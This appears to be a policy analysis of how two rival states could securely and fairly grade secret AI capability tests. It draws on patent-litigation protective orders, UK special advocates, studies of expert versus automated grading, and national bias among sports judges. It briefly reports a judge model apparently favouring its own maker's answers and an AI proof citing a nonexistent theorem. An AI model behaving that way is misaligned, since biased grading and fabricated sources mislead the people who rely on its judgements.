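When American companies sue each other over software, one side's experts may have to read the other's source code. The Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a template from the federal court that covers Silicon Valley, includes optional rules for this. The experts read the code on a secured computer in a room with no internet access, and they may not copy it to any device. The code's owner may watch them, but only to make sure nobody is recording. In *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013), the same court also approved a ban on phones and had the reviewers take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied.

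A grading room could adopt nearly all of this. It shouldn't ban notes completely, because a grader who reaches answer 180 needs to know how they treated the same fault in answer 3. Graders could keep their notes on the room's computers and leave them there. They would also need an offline library of scientific papers to replace the internet. These rules would stop someone from leaving with a table of 40 quantities, which few people could memorise, but would do almost nothing to protect a secret that fits in one sentence.

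American courts use the patent prosecution bar to limit how people can use confidential information they remember. Prosecuting a patent means applying for it and negotiating its wording with the patent office. A lawyer who has seen a competitor's unreleased product could unintentionally word a client's application so that it covers that product. The Northern District of California's optional clause therefore bars anyone who has read the most sensitive material from prosecuting patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends.

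The leading decision on these bars is *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), from the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that specialises in patents. A company called Island had sued Deutsche Bank over three patents on a deposit service and had 19 related applications pending, at least 15 of them unpublished. Deutsche Bank wanted a bar on any lawyer who saw its confidential technical documents. The lower court agreed but exempted Island's lead lawyer, who also handled its patents.

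The judges thought that a promise to use the documents only for the lawsuit was normally enough. But they accepted that honest people can fail to keep such a promise, quoting an earlier court's remark that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information". Under their ruling, whoever wants a bar must show that its trigger, scope, length and subject matter reasonably reflect the risk. A side that wants an exemption for one of its lawyers must show that the lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions on the subject of the lawsuit, and that losing the lawyer threatens more harm than accidental misuse would. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to decide again on that basis.

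This approach depends on what a person will do next, not on their job title. A lawyer who only files patent paperwork can be exempt, while one who decides what an application should claim probably cannot. A similar rule for graders might let a neutral biologist keep teaching but bar them from advising either state's AI laboratories. The Federal Circuit also conceded that the qualities that make a lawyer valuable often create the risk. Graders pose the same problem because the expert most likely to spot the faulty step is also the one best able to use the correct version.

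Patent lawyers Juo and Pitman (2010) think courts worry too much about accidental misuse. In *A Prosecution Bar in Patent Litigation Should Be the Exception*, written shortly before the Deutsche Bank ruling, they object that a bar can exclude the lawyer who understands the technology best. They see little danger because a patent lawyer describes what someone else has already invented and cannot later add material that the original application lacked. That argument is reasonable for lawyers, but it strengthens the case for restricting graders, because a working scientist chooses what to try next, and one remembered result could influence that choice without the scientist noticing.

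A bar can also protect the person who reads the secrets. In *Is Litigation Counsel Who Also Engages in Competitive Decision-Making Wrong for the Part?*, Hricik (2014) warns that without a bar, a lawyer who has seen a competitor's documents may be accused of using them. He cites a case in which a trial court penalised a lawyer for changing a patent application to include words from the other side's documents. The appeals court reversed this because the lawyer had used the same words before. A neutral grader could prepare for such a dispute by leaving a sealed description of their current research with a third party before entering the room. Hricik also warns that courts which impose bars too often will raise costs and deprive clients of qualified lawyers.

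The biggest obstacle to copying these rules is enforcement. An American court can punish lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit, but no court has that power over graders from both A and B. An employment bar also restricts only the grader's own work. If one of B's graders describes an answer to a colleague who then does the research, A loses the secret even though the grader obeyed the rule. Employment limits are therefore more useful for neutrals, who may have no government that wants to question them, than for the two states' own experts.

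### Special advocates and limits on contact

Britain restricts whom special advocates may talk to after they read secret evidence. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can let the government rely on secret evidence that the person suing it never sees. A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, reads the evidence and argues on that person's behalf. The advocate may speak freely with the person and their ordinary lawyers until the secret evidence arrives, after which any message about the case needs permission.

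This rule makes it harder to find errors. The advocate may read that the client attended a meeting on a certain date but cannot ask where the client was that day. Ian Macdonald, a barrister and former special advocate, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "very often impossible" to challenge the secret evidence, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In its reply to Ouseley, the UK government defended the procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security.

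Graders would lose accuracy in much the same way. If a protocol depends on an obscure enzyme, they cannot phone the one colleague who works on it. If ten answers deserve a 9 but the graders can't tell and give each a 5, the average falls by 0.2 points, enough to bring a model that deserved 6.1 below the threshold.

The British system offers a partial remedy, in which a government team not working on the lawsuit can check an advocate's message for secrets and pass it on. In a grading room, one official from each state could do this for technical questions to outside experts, perhaps mixing the real question with several irrelevant ones. This would be slow, and seven graders might be waiting for the reply. Special advocates told Ouseley that the government missed its own 24-hour target even for routine procedural requests.

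Ouseley had not seen or heard of any evidence that a special advocate had accidentally disclosed secret material. That is encouraging, but an unnoticed leak would leave no evidence, and these advocates were protecting their own state's secrets. He still considered the risk real, because people can give things away through questions, answers, silences or gestures. One of B's graders might say nothing about the test, yet fail to object when a colleague at home proposes a method that A's model has just shown to be useless.

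The risk continues into later work. Before a special advocate meets the client's lawyers in a new case, the government may run a "taint check" to see whether secrets from an earlier case could slip out. Ouseley thought some check was necessary, but the advocates complained that it could take weeks and that officials didn't explain results that seemed inconsistent. He therefore recommended published guidance, brief reasons and a quick review. Repeated AI tests would need something similar. A neutral expert who has graded A's model knows things that could affect how they grade B's, but a rule against grading both would shrink an already small pool of experts with every test.

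People may also refuse to work under such restrictions. In UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021), a special advocate introduced a joint submission that 33 special advocates had made to Ouseley's review. In April 2024, 25 special advocates told the attorney general that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects (Rogerson, 2024). Their complaints went beyond the limits on contact. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) criticised the government for failing to engage with them after Ouseley called for urgent action on their support and facilities.

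A ban on contact is most useful to a joint panel during marking, when it stops a state from instructing its graders. Once the graders go home, neither state can check what the other asks its own graders. B should therefore choose its secret questions assuming that A's government will learn everything A's graders read, and A should assume that B's government will learn any of its model's answers that B's graders read.

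## Experiments on how reliably experts grade open-ended answers

Exposing secret answers to human graders is worthwhile only if they grade accurately. The closest evidence comes from experiments since 2025 in which several experts graded the same AI answers, often alongside automated graders. Experts tend to agree about very good and very bad answers but disagree about those in between. On some tasks, an automated grader agrees with the experts almost as well as they agree with each other.

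### Measuring agreement and error

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two graders reach the same verdict. Suppose two biologists each decide whether 100 protocols would work. Both say yes to 70 and no to 10, and they disagree about the other 20, so their raw agreement is 80%. But each said yes 80 times. Two people who each said yes at random 80% of the time, without reading anything, would agree on about 68% of the protocols (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

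A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agree. If each biologist had approved only 50 protocols, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same raw agreement of 80% would give a kappa of 0.6. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test of medical AI, two physicians judged whether AI answers met written criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, for a kappa of 0.512.

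For marks from 0 to 10, exact agreement is too strict a test. Two experts in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) gave exactly the same score to only 32.3% of 65 answers, but a difference of one point lowers that figure as much as a difference of five. Mean absolute error, the average distance between a grader's marks and the marks taken as correct, is more informative. If a grader gives 6, 3 and 9 to answers that deserve 5, 3 and 7, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. Dividing the mean by the length of the scale, here 10, gives a normalised error of 0.1, which can be compared across tests with different scales.

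Mean absolute error ignores the direction of errors, so it can't distinguish a constant bias from random errors, which largely cancel over 200 answers. Many studies report correlation, which doesn't detect a constant bias because it only measures whether two graders' marks rise and fall together.

Researchers usually treat the average of several experts' marks as the correct mark. A grader with zero error therefore matches that average, which may be wrong.

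### RAND's test of automated graders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a language model to mark open-ended answers. It used four sets of material that people had already marked, and treated those marks as correct. The sets were 235 school essays, 596 AI replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about making bacteria that secrete a type of toxin, and the records of 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA from a supplier. Three biologists with doctorates had marked each biology answer against a list of up to 22 points, and Dev and colleagues averaged their scores.

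The simplest method, a single rubric, puts the question, the answer and the full marking scale into one prompt. In the second method, a model rewrites the rubric first. In the third, it marks each item on a list yes or no, and in the fourth, it breaks the rubric into weighted criteria. In the fifth, a program called DSPy tunes the instructions on artificial examples. Dev and colleagues tried each method with five models. The normalised errors for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, were as follows.

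| Grader | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4.1, rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| GPT-4.1, separate yes-or-no items | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1, weighted criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1, tuned instructions | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
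| Human non-experts | 0.159 | not tested | 0.187 | not tested |

The single rubric was the best method or close to it on all four sets. On the harmful requests and the DNA orders, it cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker automated graders. More elaborate methods often did worse. Marking the biology answers item by item cut the error of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.263 to 0.155, but it slightly raised GPT-4.1's error, although that difference could be due to chance. Two states that split a rubric into small items therefore may not get more accurate marking from a strong judge model.

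The human non-experts who marked the biology answers were three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. Their error was 0.187, equivalent to about 1.9 points on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with 1.2 points for GPT-4.1. But when Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap fell to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The baseline error in that calculation was 0.137, which is probably the error of one assistant. If so, that assistant did almost as well as GPT-4.1 and the other two averaged about 0.21, so the result depends heavily on who took part. The team calculated that the study could reliably detect only gaps of 8 percentage points or more, so the lack of significance doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 and the assistants were equally good.

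On the essays, GPT-4.1 beat three administrative assistants by 3 percentage points, and that difference was significant.

The difference in cost is much clearer. Each research assistant took about four hours to mark the 48 biology answers at $60 an hour, or $240. GPT-4.1 marked them in 16 seconds for about 16 cents, 1,500 times less. Even at the rates of an online crowd-work platform, human marking would cost 400 times more than the software. These figures exclude the cost of the original expert marks, which were needed to measure the software's accuracy.

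Dev and colleagues didn't compare the software with an individual expert, which is the comparison that matters for a grading room. A fourth biologist would also have differed from the average of the other three. The software would be a poor substitute if that biologist's error had been 0.05, but the better grader if it had been 0.15. The strongest grader in the study was GPT-4.1, and current models are far more capable. But the answers were also easier to grade, since they came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023 whose mistakes are probably more obvious than those of a leading model today.

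### Experts and software on the same answers

For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations set tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Three experts judged each piece of AI work, and a comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

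These percentages give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. On this measure, two people who guessed at random, with the same odds of giving each verdict, would agree at least 50% of the time. The experts' agreement was therefore at most 42% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and the software's was at most 31%.

The automated grader matched the experts less well when it judged the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. In a test between rivals, this preference could work against A if A built the judge, because the judge might overrate the answers of A's model.

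The largest set of expert grades comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met a given criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. On a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%.

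Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why the physicians disagreed. A physician's overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. Almost all the rest depended on the particular case. Excluding the seven physicians with the most unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing the harshest and most generous graders would have done little to reduce disagreement. The physicians disagreed most on borderline answers, but this is partly true by definition, since an answer that half of them approve is one they disagree on.

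Graders agree much more often when the criteria are factual. *MKA* (2026) tested AI agents on professional tasks, using criteria that covered such things as computed values and required fields. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, and the automated grader agreed with them on 96.2%. Chance agreement would have been 57.6%, which gives the software a kappa of 0.911. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), by contrast, the graders wrote their own rubrics independently. Only 46.7% of expert pairs came within ten percentage points of each other, compared with 40% of expert-software pairs. A shared rubric is therefore probably worth the weeks A and B would need to negotiate one. But making the criteria more factual also weakens the case for using human graders.

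### Referees for mathematical proofs

The experiment that most resembles a grading room comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten such problems and obtained 39 attempted proofs. They recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, and two or three of them refereed each proof. The referees met at Harvard in June 2026 and read the proofs under random animal names that hid which system had written them. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had to reach their own verdicts.

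Each referee chose one of four verdicts (essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject) rather than giving a mark out of ten. When some referees asked how to distinguish minor from major revisions, the organisers told them to call an error minor only if they were so confident another specialist could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction. Graders of the protocols in B's test could use a similar rule, treating a fault as fatal unless a competent technician would notice and correct it without advice.

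In most sets, the referees recommended the same verdict, and the hardest decisions were again at a boundary. One proof in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, relied on a claim that its citations didn't support. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. Partial credit was similarly hard to judge in *GTBench* (2026), where pairs of experts marked AI answers to graduate problems in graph theory. Their kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.77.

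Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, later tested whether software could find the errors that the First Proof referees had found. They selected 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these were flawed, with 24 errors in total. An ordinary judge model based on GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in one run. A version that first broke each proof into self-contained steps found 66%, and repeated runs raised this to 71%. With both methods, about a quarter of the errors the software reported matched nothing the referees had reported. Leaving out the proofs on which the referees disagreed probably made the task easier.

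Grading software that misses errors gives marks that are too high. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official human graders at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad gave one point out of seven to each of two AI proofs that model graders had credited. In *QEDBench* (2026), judge models also gave university-level proofs higher scores than experts did. If a judge model overscored A's protocols to the same degree, it would raise the average towards the danger threshold.

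High correlations can hide a grader's consistent error. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automated grader and human experts marked 840 solutions by 14 models. Each model's average mark from the automated grader correlated closely with its average from the experts, at 0.93 on advanced problems and 0.96 on basic ones, so the automated grader could rank the models well. But A and B need to know whether one model's average is above 6, and a grader can rank models perfectly while giving every model a point too much.

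### When the model knows more than its graders

All these comparisons assume that the experts' verdicts are correct. That assumption becomes doubtful once a model is better at the subject than the experts who grade its answers.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The team asked for numerical answers to avoid using a judge model, which could have added its own errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. When the team consulted the specialists again, the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers were right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

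Rechecking the answers that differ from the reference would catch many errors that could change the result of B's test, though not mistakes that the model and the specialist share. Suppose 5 of B's 200 reference answers are wrong, and the graders who trust them give a 2 to protocols that deserve a 9. The average falls by 0.175 points, enough to bring a model that deserved 6.1 below the threshold. B would gladly correct such mistakes, since it wants to know if A's model is dangerous. A's graders may be the first to notice that their own model is right, but they have a reason not to say so.

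Human review can also miss errors in material that software is supposed to check. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated the main statements of 50 papers into the language of a proof checker and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. If a translation is wrong, the proof checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

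A common reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding the two numbers took a computer months. The First Proof results partly support this. One problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, had taken its authors four to five weeks to solve. Three referees, who met for two days, all judged an AI system's proof essentially flawless, even though it took a different route from the authors' own.

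But checking an answer is easier than producing one only if the grader can follow every step that matters. In the matroid proof, the referees had to start working out the missing argument themselves. A referee of another proof considered it essentially flawless but "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences said that some AI solutions in First Proof's first batch, which had no formal grading, were nearly impossible to vet.

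AI mistakes can also be hard to find because they differ from human ones. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI proofs often covered routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid describes errors one would not expect from anyone who understood the terms. Experts usually take fluent technical language as a sign of competence, which can mislead them when they grade AI answers.

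The reply is weakest for laboratory protocols. A proof contains everything needed to check it, apart from the results it cites. But if a protocol depends on an enzyme surviving a day at room temperature, reading the protocol won't show whether it does. When the method is new and nobody has published the measurement, the graders can only estimate. They might then give low marks to steps that would work, if the model has better judgement about chemistry than any of the seven graders, and they could give high marks to a plausible step that would fail.

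Graders probably become less reliable as models improve. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As the models approached the professionals' standard, the experts had fewer differences to judge by.

The graders could use software to find possible faults and then judge those faults themselves. This worked for the mathematical statements, where people reviewed every mistake that the AI models reported. If A and B each brought a model to look for faults in the protocols, A would have a reason to bring one that reported too many, and B one that reported too few. The graders could combine the two lists and check each reported fault. A false report would waste some of their time but needn't change the mark. They could still miss a fault that neither model reported, but reading the whole answer would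 give them a chance to find it.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistance doesn't simply pull people towards the AI's opinion. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges began receiving an AI-written summary of each proof partway through the project. Their agreement with that model's verdicts didn't change significantly. The judges could also decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise. Cleared graders should have the same option, because a recorded score doesn't show whether the grader was guessing.

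### Differences from a grading room

Cleared graders would mark the answers that software couldn't settle. They would probably agree about as often as the physicians did, and much less than the experts who checked factual criteria. That may be good enough for an average over 200 answers. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* gave whole answers scores that differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. If their errors were independent and followed a bell curve, each physician's typical error was about 0.2. With errors of that size, one grader's average over 200 answers would be uncertain by roughly 0.015. Averaging the scores of seven graders would reduce this uncertainty further, but not the error from mistakes they all make.

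Cleared graders could face worse working conditions than the experts in these experiments. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts spent an hour or more on each comparison. At that rate, each cleared grader would need about five working weeks for the 200 protocols. The First Proof referees also needed access to published papers. One AI system "proved" a result by citing a nonexistent theorem that exactly matched the question, and all three referees caught it. Graders without internet access could check such a citation only if their offline library held the cited paper. Otherwise they would have to treat the claim as unsupported, which would penalise a correct answer with an obscure source.

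Withholding context would also make grading less accurate. In HealthBench, missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Borgohain and Mariathas studied gaps in the patients' questions, not facts hidden from the graders, but their result suggests that B should state the conditions of each task fully, even where this reveals a little more about what B fears.

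Finding qualified people was difficult even when no clearance was required. The First Proof organisers asked the people who wrote the problems to suggest referees, and needed several rounds of invitations to find three for each problem. They could hide which AI system had written each proof. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to do the same, but their experts might have guessed the model from its style, and Grok's answers sometimes included its name. In the grading room, everyone knows that A's model wrote the answers. Control answers would make this less certain, but only if they read like the work of A's model, so a public model with a recognisable style would be a poor source for them.

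The physicians, professionals and mathematicians in these studies also had no national stake in the result. Individual leniency had little effect on the HealthBench physicians' grades, and because some physicians were more lenient than others, many of these small biases would cancel in an average. But three graders whose government wants a high or low average may all be biased in the same direction.

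## Scoring records on national bias, and how panel rules limit it

No public data show how graders from rival states would mark the same AI answers. Judged sport is the best substitute, because several judges of known nationality score the same performance and many federations publish every mark. When one judge shares the athlete's nationality, the gap between that judge's mark and the other judges' marks gives a first estimate of national bias.

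The estimate of national bias needs a correction, because some judges are generous to everyone. Suppose a judge gives a compatriot 8.5 while the other judges average 8.0, and normally marks foreign athletes 0.2 above the panel. The national bias is then about 0.3. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that 17 made no such correction. The 12 studies with the strongest methods all found favouritism towards compatriots in at least some disciplines.

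### The size of the bias

Sports use different scales, so researchers often divide the bias by the standard deviation of the judges' marks for one performance, which measures how much judges normally differ. Braeunig reports biases of 13% to 50% of that standard deviation. If graders' marks for the same protocol had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an equivalent bias would be about 0.2 to 0.75 points.

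A bias of that size could decide the result of B's test. Suppose A's model deserves an average of 5.8, B's three graders mark 0.75 points too high, and A's three mark 0.2 points too low. The two biases partly cancel, but the average score from the seven graders still rises to 6.04, just above the danger threshold.

*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) gives the most detailed gymnastics figures. It covers 21 competitions, including the 2016 Olympics, and treats the median mark as the true quality of each routine. In men's artistic gymnastics, 909 of the 46,748 marks went to a judge's compatriot. Judges in this discipline mark excellent routines much more precisely than mediocre ones, with a typical error of 0.09 points for a routine worth 9.5 and 0.31 for one worth 7.0. Heiniger and Mercier therefore expressed bias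 as a multiple of the typical error at each level of quality.

Heiniger and Mercier found that gymnastics judges gave compatriots a bonus of 0.43 times the typical judging error, rising to 0.68 times for the top eight finalists. For those finalists, the bonus was worth only 0.06 to 0.15 points out of 10. But when the researchers removed the marks judges gave compatriots in the all-around finals, the ranking changed in 42% of the finals, and the medallists changed in one. They found no favouritism in trampoline or acrobatic gymnastics.

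Some judges favored their compatriots by two to three times the typical error, while others marked their compatriots down. Judges from South Korea had a much higher average bias than Dutch judges, but both countries had good and bad judges. A person's marking record would therefore be more useful than their nationality when A and B strike each other's nominees. Few cleared biologists will have such a record, so the states might have to create one by having them mark practice answers.

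In *Taste or Strategy?*, Liu and Shen (2026) analysed 206,983 figure skating scores that 620 judges gave between 2016 and 2026. Judges gave compatriots an average bonus of 1.73% of a top score, or about 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The bonus was largest in ice dance and in the parts of a performance that depend most on a judge's interpretation. That would be a reason to use a tight rubric, but Braeunig notes that few studies have tested this pattern rigorously and that two of them found no difference between subjective and objective scoring.

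The skating judges also marked down their compatriots' close rivals. The penalty in the second half of a contest was only 0.2% of a top score, but when three or four judges imposed it, it added up to between 36% and 48% of a compatriot's bonus. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant penalty of this kind in gymnastics.

### Whether judges do it on purpose

A judge might favour compatriots without meaning to. Skaters and judges from the same country may share a taste in choreography, and a judge who has watched a skater for years may notice strengths that others miss. If biologists from A and B trained in different laboratory traditions, they could disagree about protocols for similar reasons.

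Liu and Shen separated strategy from taste and familiarity by looking at when each skater performed. In some contests a random draw sets the order, so taste and familiarity should affect scores for early and late skaters equally. Yet the bonus judges gave compatriots shrank as the contest went on. Liu and Shen think judges give an early compatriot a larger bonus because they don't yet know how much help the skater will need. They calculate that at least a fifth of the average bonus comes from something other than taste or familiarity.

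The penalty on rivals is stronger evidence of intent. In the second half of a contest, judges took 0.26% of a top score off a rival who skated soon after the judge's compatriot, but only while the compatriot still had a chance of a good result.

Graders should not see a running average. If state A's graders knew that the model's average was 6.1 with 50 answers left, they could work out how many points they needed to remove. Without the average, they could still mark everything low, but they would not know how much was enough. They might then mark lower than they needed to, and a larger bias is easier to detect.

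Sports records may understate the national bias to expect in a test between rival states. An unfavourable result could restrict an important AI model, which gives a government more reason to instruct its experts than a medal would. National blocs would also be larger, since A and B would each supply three of the seven graders, while a skating panel has at most one judge from each country. Heiniger and Mercier could treat the median as the true score because most judges on a panel had no compatriot competing, whereas only one grader on the joint panel would be neutral.

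### Whether the other judges resist or join in

The effect of one biased judge depends partly on how the other judges respond. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found favouritism in both figure skating and ski jumping, but ski jumping judges compensated for it. A later summary, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014), explains that when an athlete had a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges lowered their marks slightly, so the athlete gained nothing overall.

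In skating, by contrast, a skater with a compatriot on the panel also received higher marks from the other judges, and most of the benefit came from them. Zitzewitz interprets this as vote trading, in which judges exchange favours for their own countries' skaters. Skaters also gained from having compatriots on the panels of other events, where those compatriots could return a favour.

He links the difference to who chose the judges. Ski jumping's international federation tended to pick the least biased judges for the Olympics, whereas national skating federations picked the most biased. Ambitious ski jumping judges therefore had a reason to score fairly in smaller contests, while ambitious skating judges had a reason to favor their own country's skaters. A and B would appoint their own graders, as the skating federations did. Letting each state strike the other's nominees would weaken the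 reward for loyalty, but a state could still nominate only loyal people.

Favouritism towards compatriots is well established, but later research casts doubt on vote trading and compensation. Liu and Shen found that the extra marks from other countries' judges became much smaller after they accounted for performance quality, including a skater's past results and choreographer. An improving skater may get higher marks from everyone just as her federation begins to send judges to major events. Braeunig cites studies in which compensation in ski jumping weakened or reversed, depending on how researchers treated home advantage and spectators.

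Favouritism in ski jumping has persisted. Science Norway describes a later study that found a bias of 0.22 points among one country's judges. For comparison, marks for the same jump have a standard deviation of about 0.3.

If A's and B's models both take tests, A's graders could trade favors with B's by marking B's model too low in return for the same treatment, which would keep both models below the danger threshold. Only the neutral grader would have no part in the bargain. Control answers could reveal the trade, because both blocs would be marking too low.

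### Secrecy, scrutiny and trimming

Skating's governing body, the International Skating Union, changed its rules after a French judge said in 2002 that her federation had pressed her to favour a Russian pair. It enlarged the panels, made the scoring more objective and stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It discarded the scores of three of the 12 judges, chosen at random. Anonymity, like a secret ballot, lets a judge who has promised a favour break the promise without the other side finding out.

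Zitzewitz found that bias grew by about 20% after judging became anonymous. With the judges' names hidden, he could measure only the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, which combines favouritism with any vote trading. Braeunig reports that this advantage fell from 17.8% to 13.7% relative to the spread of judges' marks. Both findings can be true if the new scoring system spread the marks out more. Because the union changed so many rules at once, researchers cannot isolate the effect of anonymity, but there is little sign in the data that it helped.

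The union restored the judges' names in 2016. The average bonus judges gave compatriots then fell from 2.43% of a top score in the first two seasons to 1.92%, and to 1.44% from 2021. The first fall came after the union suspended two Chinese judges for national bias and required its reviewers to report suspected cases. The second coincided with more detailed reviews and another suspension. The union also changed the marking scale before the first fall, so greater scrutiny may not explain the whole decline.

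Graders in a grading room could check each other's marks under code names, while the neutral kept the list of real names for an appeal. B's graders could then give an honest low mark and tell their government they had marked differently, because they couldn't take home any proof of their marks. Colleagues may still recognise each other by their arguments.

Evidence from sport also supports locking marks before discussion. Mercier and Heiniger's *Judging the Judges* (2018) cites research showing that gymnastics judges conform to their colleagues when they receive open feedback on the marks. Such conformity would make a panel look more reliable than it is.

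Many sports also trim the marks, dropping the highest and lowest before averaging the rest. This removes some biased marks and might also persuade judges to mark more honestly. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, tested that idea in freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a U-shaped channel of snow. Until 2018, five judges marked each run out of 100 and all their marks counted. After that, most panels had six judges and dropped the highest and lowest marks.

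Across 29,383 marks, the average bonus for a compatriot fell by 66%, from 0.365 points to 0.125. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the sixth judge could explain a reduction of at most 20%. But the overall fall was not statistically significant. The fall in the men's finals, from 0.635 points to 0.105, was significant, while the bonus in the women's finals hardly changed. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for extreme differences between judges soon afterwards. Trimming may have made the judges more honest, but the alert and the lack of overall significance weaken the evidence.

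Trimming removes less bias than it might seem to, even if judges don't change their behaviour. A judge with a small bias often gives a mark in the middle of the panel's range, which trimming doesn't remove. If the judge's mark is the highest, trimming removes it but keeps the next highest, which it would otherwise have removed. Liu and Shen find that trimming removes only a small part of a typical bias on nine-judge skating panels.

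Liu and Shen also simulated new random judging panels for figure skating at the 2026 Winter Olympics. A different couple won ice dance in 45% to 57% of the draws, and a different skater won the women's title in 20% to 27%. Liu and Shen recommend keeping judges from the leading skaters' federations off the panel where possible. In AI testing, that would mean using graders from neither rival state.

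### How the Mathematical Olympiad settles marks

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives national loyalty an official role in grading. Each country sends up to six students, who write solutions to six problems worth seven points each. A team's leader and deputy read their own students' scripts and argue for the marks they think the scripts deserve. They negotiate with coordinators, mathematicians appointed by the host country, who have read the same scripts against an agreed marking scheme. The two sides normally settle on a mark. If they can't, the dispute goes to the chief coordinator, and a jury of all the team leaders has the final decision.

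The host's coordinators would have a conflict of interest over their own country's students, so the leader of the country that proposed the problem takes their place for the host's scripts. That leader knows the problem well and has no student's mark at stake in the discussion.

A and B could adopt the same division of roles. A's experts would point out faults in the answers, B's experts would defend them, and neutral coordinators would set the marks. This arrangement would not require A's and B's experts to be impartial, and each side would have a reason to find evidence that the other might overlook.

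The rule for the host's team is harder to apply here, because B wrote all the questions and wants a particular result. The nearest equivalent would be an expert from a third country who had studied B's reference answers in advance. The Olympiad can draw on about a hundred countries, most of which have little stake in any one script's score. Two rival states would have to recruit neutral coordinators, and each coordinator's decisions would matter far more than at the Olympiad.

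### Mean, median and the neutral's vote

If all seven graders keep their votes, the states must choose how to combine the marks. Suppose an answer deserves 6. State A's three graders give it 4, while State B's three and the neutral grader give it 6. The mean is 36/7, or about 5.14. The median, which is the fourth of the seven marks in order, is 6. Without the neutral grader, the mean and median would both be 5.

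| Marks for an answer worth 6 | Mean | Mean without highest and lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's graders 4, B's 6, neutral 6 | 5.14 | 5.20 | 6 |
| A's graders 4, B's 6, neutral 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |
| A's graders 4, B's 6, neutral 4 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 4 |
| A's graders 4, B's 6, no neutral | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |
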